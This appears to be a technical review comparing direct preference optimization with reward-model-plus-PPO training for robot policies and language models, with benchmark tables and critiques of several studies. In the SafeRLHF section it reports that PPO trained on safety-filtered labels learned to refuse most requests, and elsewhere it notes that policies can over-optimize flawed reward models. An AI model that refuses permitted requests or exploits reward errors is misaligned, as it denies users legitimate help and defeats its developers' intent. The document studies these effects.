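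For diffusion policies, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, avoid the problem by treating the whole chain of denoising steps as the action. Each step draws from a normal distribution with a known density, so its log-ratio is easy to compute. If the trained and reference policies share the variance $\sigma_k^2$ at step $k$, and $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are their predicted means, the implicit reward becomes

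$$\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\lVert a^{k-1}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2-\lVert a^{k-1}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}.$$

It is positive when the trained policy predicts the recorded chain better than the reference does. The system therefore has to store the intermediate values when the policy acts, and human demonstrations don't have any. To use comparisons of whole trajectories, the method also assumes that each action in the preferred trajectory was better than the action at the same moment in the other.

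Vatsa and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks that the robot could do in several ways. They chose one way as preferred, such as passing obstacles on the left, and labelled the attempts accordingly. The share of attempts that used the preferred way rose from 20% to 88% for avoiding obstacles and from 20% to 68% for pushing blocks, but the success rate at pushing fell from 58% to 53%. They compared their method only with other direct losses, so they didn't test a reward model.

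Liu (2026), in *CrossVLA*, uses a rougher substitute to train $\pi_{0.5}$, a flow-based VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. It mixes a recorded chunk $a$ with noise $z$, giving $x_t=(1-t)z+ta$, and measures how well the policy predicts the direction from noise to action:

$$\log\tilde p_\theta(a\mid s)=-\frac14\sum_{t}\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,s)-(a-z)\big\rVert^2.$$

The sum covers four values of $t$. This quantity replaces the log-probability in the DPO loss. As with ordinary DPO, the loss can fall even if the policy gets no better at predicting the preferred chunk.

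Liu reports that DPO raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s average success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, by 1.15 points over the published scores. But when Liu reran the policy without DPO, it averaged 98.0%, the same as after DPO. The experiment therefore shows that the substitute loss can train a flow policy without lowering its success rate, but not that it improves it. In the same study, DPO with ordinary token probabilities raised OpenVLA's average from 62.8% to 73.2%, though OpenVLA's published average without DPO is 76.5%.

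The missing probability is a problem for reinforcement learning too, so learning a reward model first doesn't remove the difficulty if the next step is to train the policy with PPO. PPO needs the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and *JKO-GRPO* (2026) identifies the same obstacle to online training of flow-based VLAs. *PrT-Flow* (2026) describes workarounds much like those for DPO, such as ratios for individual denoising steps and stand-ins based on flow-matching errors. *FDPP* (2025), a two-stage method for diffusion policies, fits a reward function to human comparisons of camera images, then uses online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

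### PLARE: the same labels with and without a reward model

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a more closely matched comparison, although with small policies. Its method, PLARE, uses Google's Gemini model to judge which of two segments does a task better, then trains a policy on the answers with CPL. Gemini receives three frames from each segment and a short description of the task. It describes and compares the segments, then gives a preference based on that description. Collecting 10,000 comparisons took about ten hours.

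The main baseline, RL-VLM-F, fitted a reward model to the same Gemini labels and trained a policy with implicit Q-learning. Two other baselines took rewards directly from pretrained networks that measure how well an image (CLIP) or a video (RoboCLIP) matches the task description. All the methods learned from Hejna and colleagues' MetaWorld logs, with no fresh data. These are success rates in percent, averaged over four runs:

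| Method | Drawer Open | Sweep Into | Plate Slide | Door Open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the log | 61.5 | 49.3 | 39.1 | 57.5 | 51.9 |
| CLIP reward | 63.0 | 62.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 59.5 |
| RoboCLIP reward | 69.0 | 50.0 | 33.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| RL-VLM-F | 67.4 | 65.1 | 49.0 | 65.2 | 61.7 |
| PLARE | 84.9 | 65.5 | 58.7 | 70.9 | 70.0 |
| CPL with correct labels | 87.0 | 84.0 | 57.0 | 85.0 | 78.3 |

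PLARE beat RL-VLM-F by 8 points on average, mostly because of the Drawer Open task. Some of this lead comes from tuning, since Luu and colleagues left out the pairs that Gemini labeled equal and chose the best dropout rate for each task. With those pairs included and the same dropout rate for every task, PLARE's average falls to 65.7 and its lead to 4 points. Luu and colleagues suggest that RL-VLM-F's reward model needed more tuning in the offline setting and treat this as a disadvantage, but PLARE also benefited from tuning.

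Between 19% and 31% of Gemini's labels were wrong, depending on the task. These errors seem to have lowered the scores of PLARE and the two-stage RL-VLM-F by about the same amount. PLARE scored 8 points below CPL trained on correct labels. RL-VLM-F scored 9 points below the 71.0 that P-IQL, using the same offline algorithm and 10,000 correct labels, averaged on the same four tasks in Hejna and colleagues' experiment. The second gap is a rough estimate because it compares results from two papers. These results don't clearly support Luu and colleagues' argument that label errors do more harm in a two-stage method, where they spread from the reward model to the value estimates and then to the policy.

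The researchers then tried the methods on a physical Sawyer arm, which had to lift a banana from a plate and open a drawer. They recorded 100 episodes by controlling the arm from a keyboard, about 60% of them successful, and collected 1,000 comparisons from Gemini. The CLIP reward failed completely. RL-VLM-F and PLARE both learned the tasks, and PLARE had the highest success rates. Each method had only ten trials, so even a difference of nine successes to six could easily be due to chance.

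A fully matched test on hardware would give a direct method and a two-stage method the same large policy, preference labels, robot time and tuning. The Sawyer experiment comes closest, since both methods used the same recordings and labels and neither collected more data. But its policy was far smaller than a VLA, and the methods differed in their use of both value learning and a reward model. GRAPE trained a VLA and tested it on a physical robot, but did not include a two-stage baseline.

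### Learned scores for large policies

An explicit score can also improve a flow policy without requiring action probabilities, if the robot uses the score while it acts. In *PreferenceFlow*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with $\pi_{0.5}$ on a Franka arm that had to plug in Ethernet, USB, SATA and charger connectors. They first trained the policy on 50 demonstrations per task, then froze it.

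The preferences came from human interventions. When the robot was going wrong, an operator took over. The system paired each ten-step chunk of the operator's movement, a third of a second long, with a chunk the policy would have produced from the same starting point. It counted the human's chunk as preferred, so nobody had to compare clips. Each of the 50 intervention episodes per task contained only two to five seconds of human control.

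A Bradley-Terry loss trained a score $F_\phi(s,a)$ on these pairs. As the flow turns noise into an action, the robot nudges it towards a higher score:

$$a_{t+\delta}=a_t+\delta\big(v_\theta(s,a_t,t)+\lambda\,\nabla_{\hat a_1}F_\phi(s,\hat a_1)\big),$$

where $\hat a_1$ is an estimate of the finished action, $\delta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the nudge. The table gives average success rates over 200 trials, except that the researchers give no separate trial count for choosing among five samples.

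| Method | Feedback | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | None | 69.0 |
| Value model that steers the policy (QGF) | Success or failure of whole attempts | 76.0 |
| Learned starting noise (FlowDAgger) | Interventions | 78.5 |
| Fine-tuning the policy to imitate the operator | Interventions | 84.5 |
| PreferenceFlow | Interventions, paired with robot actions | 90.5 |
| Best of five samples, using PreferenceFlow's score | Interventions, paired with robot actions | 92.0 |

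All the methods started from the same policy, and QGF steered it using a network with the same architecture. QGF's lower score therefore suggests that preferences over brief corrections guided the policy better than success labels did. However, the training data also differed, because QGF learned from 50 failed attempts and the demonstrations, not from the interventions.

The 6-point lead over fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning used only the operator's actions, while PreferenceFlow also learned from the robot's rejected ones. Tang and colleagues didn't include a DPO-style baseline, which could have trained the policy on the same pairs, so the lead might come from the rejected actions and not from having a separate score. With 200 trials per method, chance could also explain some of it.

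PreferenceFlow penalizes the score for steep gradients and for any gradient near demonstrated actions. Without these penalties, the robot became unstable. When the researchers weakened the gradient's nudge until the robot was stable again, the success rate was 69.0%, the same as with no score. A network can rank the recorded pairs well and still have a gradient that points the robot in the wrong direction between them. Choosing the best of five complete samples doesn't use the gradient and worked at least as well.

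A learned model can also guide further training of the VLA itself. Tang and colleagues describe $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a later Physical Intelligence model that learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and human interventions. A value function uses rewards rather than comparisons to estimate each action's advantage, and the VLA trains with that estimate as an additional input.

*Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving VLA with online reinforcement learning on scores from a judge. The VLA looks at a traffic scene, writes out its reasoning and plans a path. The judge grades the answer against a list of criteria, such as whether the reasoning mentions the relevant road users and whether the action is safe. A large vision-language model would be too slow to do this grading during training, so a smaller model learns to copy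 its grades. The optimizer is GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same input instead of using a value function.

Their system, VeriFine, also uses the judge to find scenes the policy handles badly and adds more of them to the training data. When progress stalls, people review disputed cases and help revise the criteria. The feedback is thus a graded score that people helped calibrate, not a pairwise preference or a success label. In the table, the fixed judge has access to human-written reference answers, and the path error is the average distance between the best of six planned paths and the recorded one.

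| Judge used for the reward | Choice of training scenes | Reasoning score | Path error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 60.6 | 1.049 |
| Fixed judge | Random | 64.0 | 1.080 |
| Fixed judge | By the same judge | 67.7 | 1.164 |
| VeriFine judge, first version | By the same judge | 67.3 | 1.106 |
| VeriFine judge, third version | By the same judge | 71.6 | 1.029 |

Every run started from the same policy and had the same training budget. With the fixed judge, about half of the 7-point improvement came from the reward and half from using the judge to select better training scenes. This second use is easy to miss in a comparison with a direct method, which could train on the same scenes.

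Better reasoning scores did not reliably mean better driving plans. Path error rose in three of the four training runs and ended only 2% below its starting value with the third judge. Zhou and colleagues show that revising a judge can keep a policy improving, but they compare judges with one another in these runs, not with a direct preference loss.

### What fresh data costs on a robot

A physical robot collects on-policy data in real time, whereas a language model can generate thousands of responses at once without damaging anything. At ten steps a second, the Sawyer arm would need about 107 hours of movement to collect the 3.84 million extra transitions that PPO used in Hejna and colleagues' simulation.

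Someone also has to put the objects back after each attempt. If an attempt lasted 200 steps, that much data would require 19,200 resets, which at 20 seconds each would take another 107 hours. Direct methods also need resets if they require pairs of trajectories from the same starting state, which Liu and colleagues say are difficult to obtain in robotics. Long runs also wear out grippers, cables and gears, and a worn robot may respond differently than it did in earlier recordings.

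Collecting on-policy data can also be unsafe, because a robot whose policy is still learning may hit the table, drop an object or move unpredictably near a person. Gong and colleagues cite danger and expense as reasons to learn from a fixed dataset instead. Zhang and colleagues considered PPO impractical for VLAs because of the cost of collecting enough attempts and defining a reward. GRAPE's physical training pairs came from only 75 attempts.

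Some systems sample new actions from the policy without executing them. PreferenceFlow samples what the robot would have done at the moment of an intervention, and VeriFine grades planned paths for recorded scenes. This uses computation instead of robot time. But the samples show only what the policy would do in recorded situations, not where those actions would have led, so neither kind of method can learn from them how to recover from the policy's own mistakes.

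## DPO against PPO in dialogue and code

Fresh data is much easier to collect for a language model than for a robot, so PPO is a practical alternative to DPO in language work. In detailed comparisons from 2024, Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead in dialogue and far ahead in programming, while Ivison and colleagues found that PPO had a small lead and that the choice of preference data mattered much more. Both groups trained 2023 Llama models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and developers have since changed the data and rewards they use. The two studies are now mainly of historical interest, though some of their side experiments are more informative than the main results.

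### Dialogue

The HH-RLHF dataset contains about 170,000 human comparisons of answers from an AI assistant. Xu and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with DPO and with PPO. They also tried iterative DPO, in which they repeated DPO on new responses labelled by a learned reward model. The table gives each model's score from a separate reward model not used in training. It also gives the results, in percent, of GPT-4's comparisons between each model's answers and those of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

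| Method | Outside score | Wins against SFT | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | | | |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53 | 31 | 16 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54 | 33 | 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58 | 29 | 13 |

GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 100 prompts, judging each pair twice with the order swapped, and contradictory verdicts were counted as ties. It preferred PPO to DPO by 42 to 30, with 28 ties, and PPO to iterative DPO by 36 to 28, with 36 ties. Without the ties, the comparison with DPO rests on 72 prompts, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five. Human raters also preferred PPO, by 45 to 29 over DPO and by 38 to 33 over iterative DPO, although they agreed with GPT-4 only about 60% of the time. PPO was probably the better method on this dataset, but the size of its lead differed between GPT-4 and the human raters.

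Iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO in outside score. Since it still uses the DPO loss, most of that gap can't come from the way PPO updates the policy. But iterative DPO adds both newly generated responses and a learned reward model, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Xu and colleagues credited PPO's advantage in their small synthetic experiment to the KL penalty on freshly generated responses. The HH-RLHF results give this explanation little support. With the penalty's weight set to zero, PPO's score fell only from 0.718 to 0.705, still far above DPO's. Doubling the usual weight lowered it more, to 0.629. The researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, which may have partly substituted for the penalty by selecting a policy from before it drifted too far.

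The amount of data also made a large difference. When Xu and colleagues trained on only one subset of helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, PPO scored 0.602, slightly less than DPO did with the full dataset.

### Safety and helpfulness

SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons, has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues combined these into one preference by choosing the more helpful response when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They then scored the trained policies with the dataset's official evaluation models. In the table, a policy with a helpfulness score of zero is as helpful as Beaver, the model released with the dataset.

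| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | −2.62 | 41.6 |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | 99.7 |
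| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | 99.9 |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5 |
| PPO after further SFT on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6 |
| PPO, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 5.88 | 92.6 |
| PPO, also without pairs of two safe responses | −8.04 | 94.9 |

Plain DPO made the model less helpful and left almost half its responses unsafe. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the general instructions the model had learned from and the responses in the preference data. Fine-tuning the model on SafeRLHF's safe responses before applying DPO raised the safety rate by 16 points and improved helpfulness. PPO was safe without this extra fine-tuning, though the fine-tuning did make it more helpful.

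Iterative DPO matched PPO's safety by the second round, but its helpfulness stayed near −3. One possible reason is that DPO's labels show only which response was preferred. PPO receives the reward model's full score, which distinguishes a slightly better answer from a much better one.

The filtering results are less favourable to PPO. When the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, the reward model learned about safety but very little about helpfulness. PPO then trained the policy to refuse most requests, since a refusal is always safe, and its helpfulness fell to −8.04. DPO's policy was more helpful and slightly safer after the same filtering. When the labels covered only part of what people wanted, optimizing a learned reward did more damage than training directly on the preferences.

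In their main comparison on SafeRLHF, Xu and colleagues compared PPO trained on all the pairs with DPO trained on the filtered pairs. This was the safest non-iterative version of DPO, but filtering had lowered its helpfulness by more than 5 points. The filter therefore partly explains DPO's low helpfulness in that comparison.

### What the theorem proves

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy the two-stage method can produce also minimizes the DPO loss, but that the two-stage method cannot produce every policy that minimizes the DPO loss. They illustrate the theorem with a three-response counterexample.

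The proof requires that the reward model reach the lowest possible loss on the comparisons and that PPO find the exact best policy for that reward model. This policy's implicit reward predicts the same preferences as the reward model, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. A policy with a lower DPO loss would have an implicit reward that fits the comparisons better than the best reward model, which is impossible. The policy from PPO therefore minimizes the DPO loss.

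This half of the theorem implies that leaving out the reward model doesn't remove the danger of over-optimization. If PPO can exploit an error in a reward model that fits the data perfectly, the resulting bad policy is also a valid solution for DPO.

The other half is much weaker. Suppose a policy minimizes the DPO loss, and we use its implicit reward as the reward model. This reward fits the comparisons as well as any reward can, and the original policy is the best policy for it, so the two-stage method can produce that policy too. The argument works whenever the implicit reward is finite for every response. This requires both the policy and the reference policy to give every response some probability, as language models ordinarily do.

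The zero reference probability in Xu and colleagues' counterexample breaks this condition. The counterexample also gives the rejected response zero probability after training, which would require an infinite gap in reward. Without the zeros, the two sets of policies are identical as long as the reward model can represent any reward function, so the theorem is no reason to expect better results from PPO. Any difference in practice must come from which of the many solutions each method finds with limited networks, data and training time.

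### Programming and PPO's tuning

APPS is a benchmark of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, with test cases that check each program. For PPO, Xu and colleagues gave a program a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, they sampled five programs per problem and used the tests to sort them into correct and incorrect. If none was correct, they used a correct solution from the dataset.

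The table combines the main results with an ablation that adds three changes to a basic version of PPO, one after another. The HH-RLHF column gives the outside score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The other columns give the percentage of APPS problems that the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved within five attempts.

| Method | HH-RLHF | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
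|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| Also with larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| Also with a moving reference policy | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Advantage normalization rescales the advantages within each batch so that a few unusually large values don't dominate an update. The basic version used batches of 64 responses, while the researchers usually used 512. The moving reference policy is a running average of the policy's recent parameters, which lets the policy keep changing without an ever larger KL penalty.

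Basic PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model. It already included several standard refinements, so a competent team could easily have built something similar and concluded that reinforcement learning makes a programming model worse. This result is the best evidence in either study for the common claim that direct methods are easier to run.

Other results in the same table limit that claim. On HH-RLHF, basic PPO, without any of the three changes, beat both versions of DPO. On APPS, basic PPO and iterative DPO both did worse than SFT. Iterative DPO fell short by much less, but it was still not a dependable alternative. Even the full version of PPO didn't always improve on SFT: with the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, it solved 29.4% of introductory problems, compared with 30.0% for SFT.

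The gap was widest on CodeContests, a harder set of programming competition problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and up to ten that passed the public tests were then run on hidden tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, SFT 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO none. AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters, had solved 16.4%.

These results aren't evidence about learned reward models, because PPO didn't use one for code. Its reward came from the test cases and was almost always right. The code experiments compare online reinforcement learning on that reward with a direct loss on pairs that the same kind of test had labelled.

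PPO also trained for up to 16 passes through the problems, and DPO for only one, because DPO had made the model worse. For CodeContests, DPO's pairs came from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, which could be very different from what Code Llama would write, while PPO learned only from programs written by the model it was training. A test on APPS shows how much this kind of mismatch can matter. The DPO model solved 0.24% of all problems when Xu and colleagues started from the pretrained 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, and 12.8% when they started from the SFT version, which was closer to the preference data. The PPO models solved 13.8% and 15.1% from the same two starting points.

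The DPO model scored zero and wrote meaningless code, which suggests that training broke down completely. One likely cause is that the DPO loss lets both responses in a pair become less probable, as Lambert illustrates with a run on a small Olmo model. Programs may be especially vulnerable because a correct program and an incorrect one can share nearly all their tokens, so making one less probable tends to make the other less probable too.

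### Data against algorithm

Ivison and colleagues varied the preference data, the algorithm, the size of the reward model and the prompts for PPO. They started from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. They trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets, then compared DPO with PPO on five of them. The scores below are averages over six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model averaged 56.8.

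| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO led DPO by an average of 0.7 points. The best dataset beat the worst by 6.3 points with either method. That comparison exaggerates the importance of data, but even moving from the middle dataset to the best one added 3.2 points under DPO, more than twice PPO's largest lead. DPO trained on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, also beat PPO trained on any other dataset. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, which scored several qualities of each response separately.

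The differences in some categories were larger than the average difference, and they went in both directions. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.3 points better on safety, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Its lead on safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where training with either method made the model much less safe, and DPO reduced safety more than PPO did. Without the safety category, DPO would have had the higher average on that dataset.

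Both studies used HH-RLHF. Xu and colleagues found PPO clearly ahead on it, while Ivison and colleagues found almost no difference. The studies used different tests, which explains at least part of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues used a judge to compare two answers to an open question, and that comparison depends on style and helpfulness, which preference training changes a good deal. Ivison and colleagues used a benchmark average that also includes factual knowledge, where neither method changed the score by as much as a point on any of the five datasets.

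Enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised mathematics scores by as much as 5 points but made little difference in other categories. Using unlabelled mathematics prompts also improved mathematics scores, especially with a better reward model, but adding such specialized prompts to a general mixture did little to raise the overall average. The two-stage method's ability to use a larger reward model and unlabelled prompts mattered less in this experiment than good preference data.

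*Tulu 3* (2024) repeated the comparison for a later open model, training a reward model on a preference mixture already used for DPO and running PPO on the same prompts. PPO did about as well as DPO but took several times as long. However, only one of the direct losses tested, a length-normalized version of DPO, improved on the starting model overall. It divides a response's implicit reward by the number of tokens, so that length alone doesn't make scores more extreme.

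### What the methods cost

In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, DPO took nine hours. The two-stage method took ten hours to train the reward model and then about three days to run PPO. The reward model therefore accounted for about an eighth of the two-stage method's time, and most of the rest was spent generating responses and learning from them.

More recent figures show the same thing on a larger scale. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the computing used for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO took 661 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and the reinforcement learning stage took about 95,900, or about 145 times as many. That stage used checkable rewards, so its total doesn't include training a reward model.

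Reinforcement learning used so much compute because the responses were long, averaging more than 10,000 tokens. Generating them took 68,500 of the GPU-hours, and the processors that updated the policy were idle about three-quarters of the time. For the version of the model that answers without long reasoning, reinforcement learning used only about seven times as much compute as DPO. A direct method that generated the same number of long responses would need most of the same compute.

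Final runs use only a small part of the total computing, because developers also run many experiments. Experiments made up 97% of the computing used for DPO across the Olmo 3 family. Even so, all the DPO runs together took about 67,000 GPU-hours, less than the single reinforcement learning stage of the largest reasoning model. DPO is easier to run mainly in that failed attempts take little computing.

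Morrison and colleagues report that the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 8 to 13 points higher than the DPO version on tests of instruction following and 5 to 6 points higher on complex reasoning.

### Post-training recipes of 2025 and 2026

Many training recipes published in the last two years use DPO as a middle stage and finish with reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. Few recipes treat DPO and reinforcement learning as alternatives, and several leave out the preference stage.

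| Model | Direct preference stage | Reward for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | None | Rules for accuracy and format |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | DPO | Checkable rewards |
| LFM2 (2025) | Length-normalized DPO on partly fresh data | Checkable rewards |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | None | Checks by a program |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | None | Rules and tests, or a learned judge where these are impossible |

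*Olmo 3* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than straight after SFT. Its preference data has little in common with the human comparisons in HH-RLHF. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on about 200,000 pairs made by a method called Delta Learning. In an example Lambert gives, a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is labeled as preferred to one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nobody has to compare the two responses, because the larger model's is assumed to be better. DPO is used here to learn from other models, so a result about human preferences may not apply.

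Lambert's other examples also still use DPO. SmolLM 3's training applied it to written-out reasoning after SFT. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 with DPO and a related loss on data scored by a learned reward model, so its recipe combined an explicit reward model with a direct loss.

Developers who leave out the learned reward model usually cite its errors. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek left it out of R1-Zero because a neural reward model may lead to over-optimization in large-scale reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used a program to check the answer to every training prompt, so that noise from a reward model wouldn't dominate the updates. This option exists only for tasks with checkable answers.

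For other tasks, DeepSeek has returned to learned judgement. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with a generative one that reasons about a response and grades it against a written list of criteria. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its answers. DeepSeek says that this needs only a small set of human annotations. Responses still receive an explicit score, as in the two-stage method, but no separate network produces it.

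DeepSeek used these rewards to train more than ten specialist models, for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then merged them into one policy by minimizing

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. Since this KL divergence is an average over the new policy's own responses, the policy has to generate them throughout training. The last stage therefore uses on-policy data with neither a reward model nor a preference loss.

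Lambert, who worked on both Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. Lambert thinks it works well when the training data comes from many different teacher models, and may add less in a cleaner recipe. Most large laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can produce better models. Lambert also thinks the exact direct loss matters far less than the base model and the data, which fits Ivison and colleagues' results, although Lambert worked on that study too.

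## The same loss on fixed data and on fresh data

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and the source of their responses, so either could explain why PPO does better when it does. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same direct loss and changed only the source of the responses. Fresh responses gave better results on all four datasets. Part of PPO's lead in other studies may therefore come from its on-policy data. But an explicit preference model still labelled the fresh responses in this experiment.

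### One loss, two sources of responses

The loss was IPO (identity policy optimisation), a relative of DPO that Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO's loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards widens. IPO sets a target for the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

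With $\beta=0.1$, the default in these experiments, the target is 5. Training therefore pushes the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's toward $e^5$, or about 148, times its value under the reference policy.

In place of human judges, the researchers used a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters, which they had trained on human comparisons. They relabelled each dataset with it and treated its labels as the truth. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they first trained a "proxy" preference model on the same pairs. At each step, the online policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the proxy chose which one was preferred, and the IPO loss updated the policy. Both policies and the proxy had 770 million parameters. Both preference models are preference predictors, like DPPO's.

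The datasets covered forum summaries, Chatbot Arena conversations, and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. The golden model compared each trained policy with a strong fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts. Tang and colleagues plotted the win rates against KL divergence from the starting policy to compare policies that had moved equally far.

With both methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, the usual sign of over-optimization. Online training reached a higher peak on every dataset, with the larger leads on summarization and helpfulness. Tuning probably doesn't explain these leads, because the online policy used a single setting, while the offline results pooled a range of learning rates, penalties and training lengths. The online setting was adapted partly from earlier work on online IPO, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference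 Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024).

The gap is puzzling because the proxy was trained only on the pairs that the offline policy also trained on, so its labels couldn't add information about the golden model's preferences. Swamy and colleagues made this objection in 2025. In ordinary reinforcement learning, fresh data does bring new information, because the environment returns a true reward. Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations for the gap.

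### Coverage and order

An online policy changes as it trains, so it sees a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this coverage explains its lead, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy's labels. A new policy that trains on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, since it starts from the same parameters and receives the same updates. Shuffling the pairs keeps the coverage the same, but each pair no longer arrives at the point in training when it was generated.

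On three of the four datasets, training on the shuffled pairs was little better than training on the original fixed ones. The shuffled data included all the proxy's extra judgements, so labels from an explicit preference model were not enough unless the policy received them at the right time.

A likely reason is that a pair from late in the run compares two responses that the starting policy would almost never write, so the new policy can learn to rank them without changing what it usually writes. A pair from the beginning is similarly unhelpful near the end, when it discourages mistakes the policy no longer makes. The timing doesn't have to be exact, since performance held steady when the researchers shuffled the data slightly and dropped only when they shuffled it more thoroughly.

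Chatbot Arena was the only dataset where offline training on the shuffled data came close to the online result, so coverage may be most of what that dataset requires. But as Tang and colleagues point out, collecting the shuffled data requires running the online method first.

### Better responses and better classifiers

To check whether poor responses in the fixed datasets were the problem, the researchers sampled both responses in each pair from a policy that had finished online training and labelled the pairs with the golden model. Offline training on these much better responses improved the starting policy only slightly. The loss compares the two responses only with each other, so it doesn't measure whether both are better than the policy's current responses.

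Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting policy. Pairing responses from early and late in online training increased the contrast between them, but that alone didn't help.

The proxy was better than the offline policies at telling good responses from bad ones, but accuracy doesn't explain which policies wrote better responses. The proxy chose correctly on about 70–90% of its training pairs, while the offline policies, which rank responses by their implicit reward, peaked at around 70%. However, the online policies had the highest win rates even though they did no better than chance on the fixed pairs. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little relation to win rate.

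IPO's loss, like DPO's, depends only on the gap, so both responses in a pair can become much less probable without raising the loss. A policy can then rank the pair correctly but rarely generate either response. Tang and colleagues found that the preferred responses in the fixed data became less probable in every kind of run, with the largest drop in offline runs. With on-policy data, a bad response that gains probability soon appears among the policy's own samples, where the proxy can reject it.

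### Other losses and larger policies

The researchers also tested Best-of-2, a loss that trains the policy to imitate the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. Online training still did better, except on Chatbot Arena, but training on the shuffled data worked about as well as training online. Coverage therefore seems to explain the gap for Best-of-2, whereas IPO also needed the data in roughly the right order. This would make sense if imitating a good response helps at any point in training, while lowering a response's probability helps only when the policy might still produce it.

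Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters also did better when trained online. The gap narrowed with policy size, and on two of the three datasets it narrowed faster with the shuffled data than with the original pairs, so order may matter less for larger models. Even the largest policy was small by current standards. All the experiments also used prompts from the training data, so they don't show how the gap would change on new prompts.

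### The labeller behind the fresh data

These experiments show that a direct loss can gain a lot from on-policy data without PPO, as iterative DPO did for Xu and colleagues. Someone or something still has to label the fresh responses, so the experiments don't show that a system can do without an explicit preference model.

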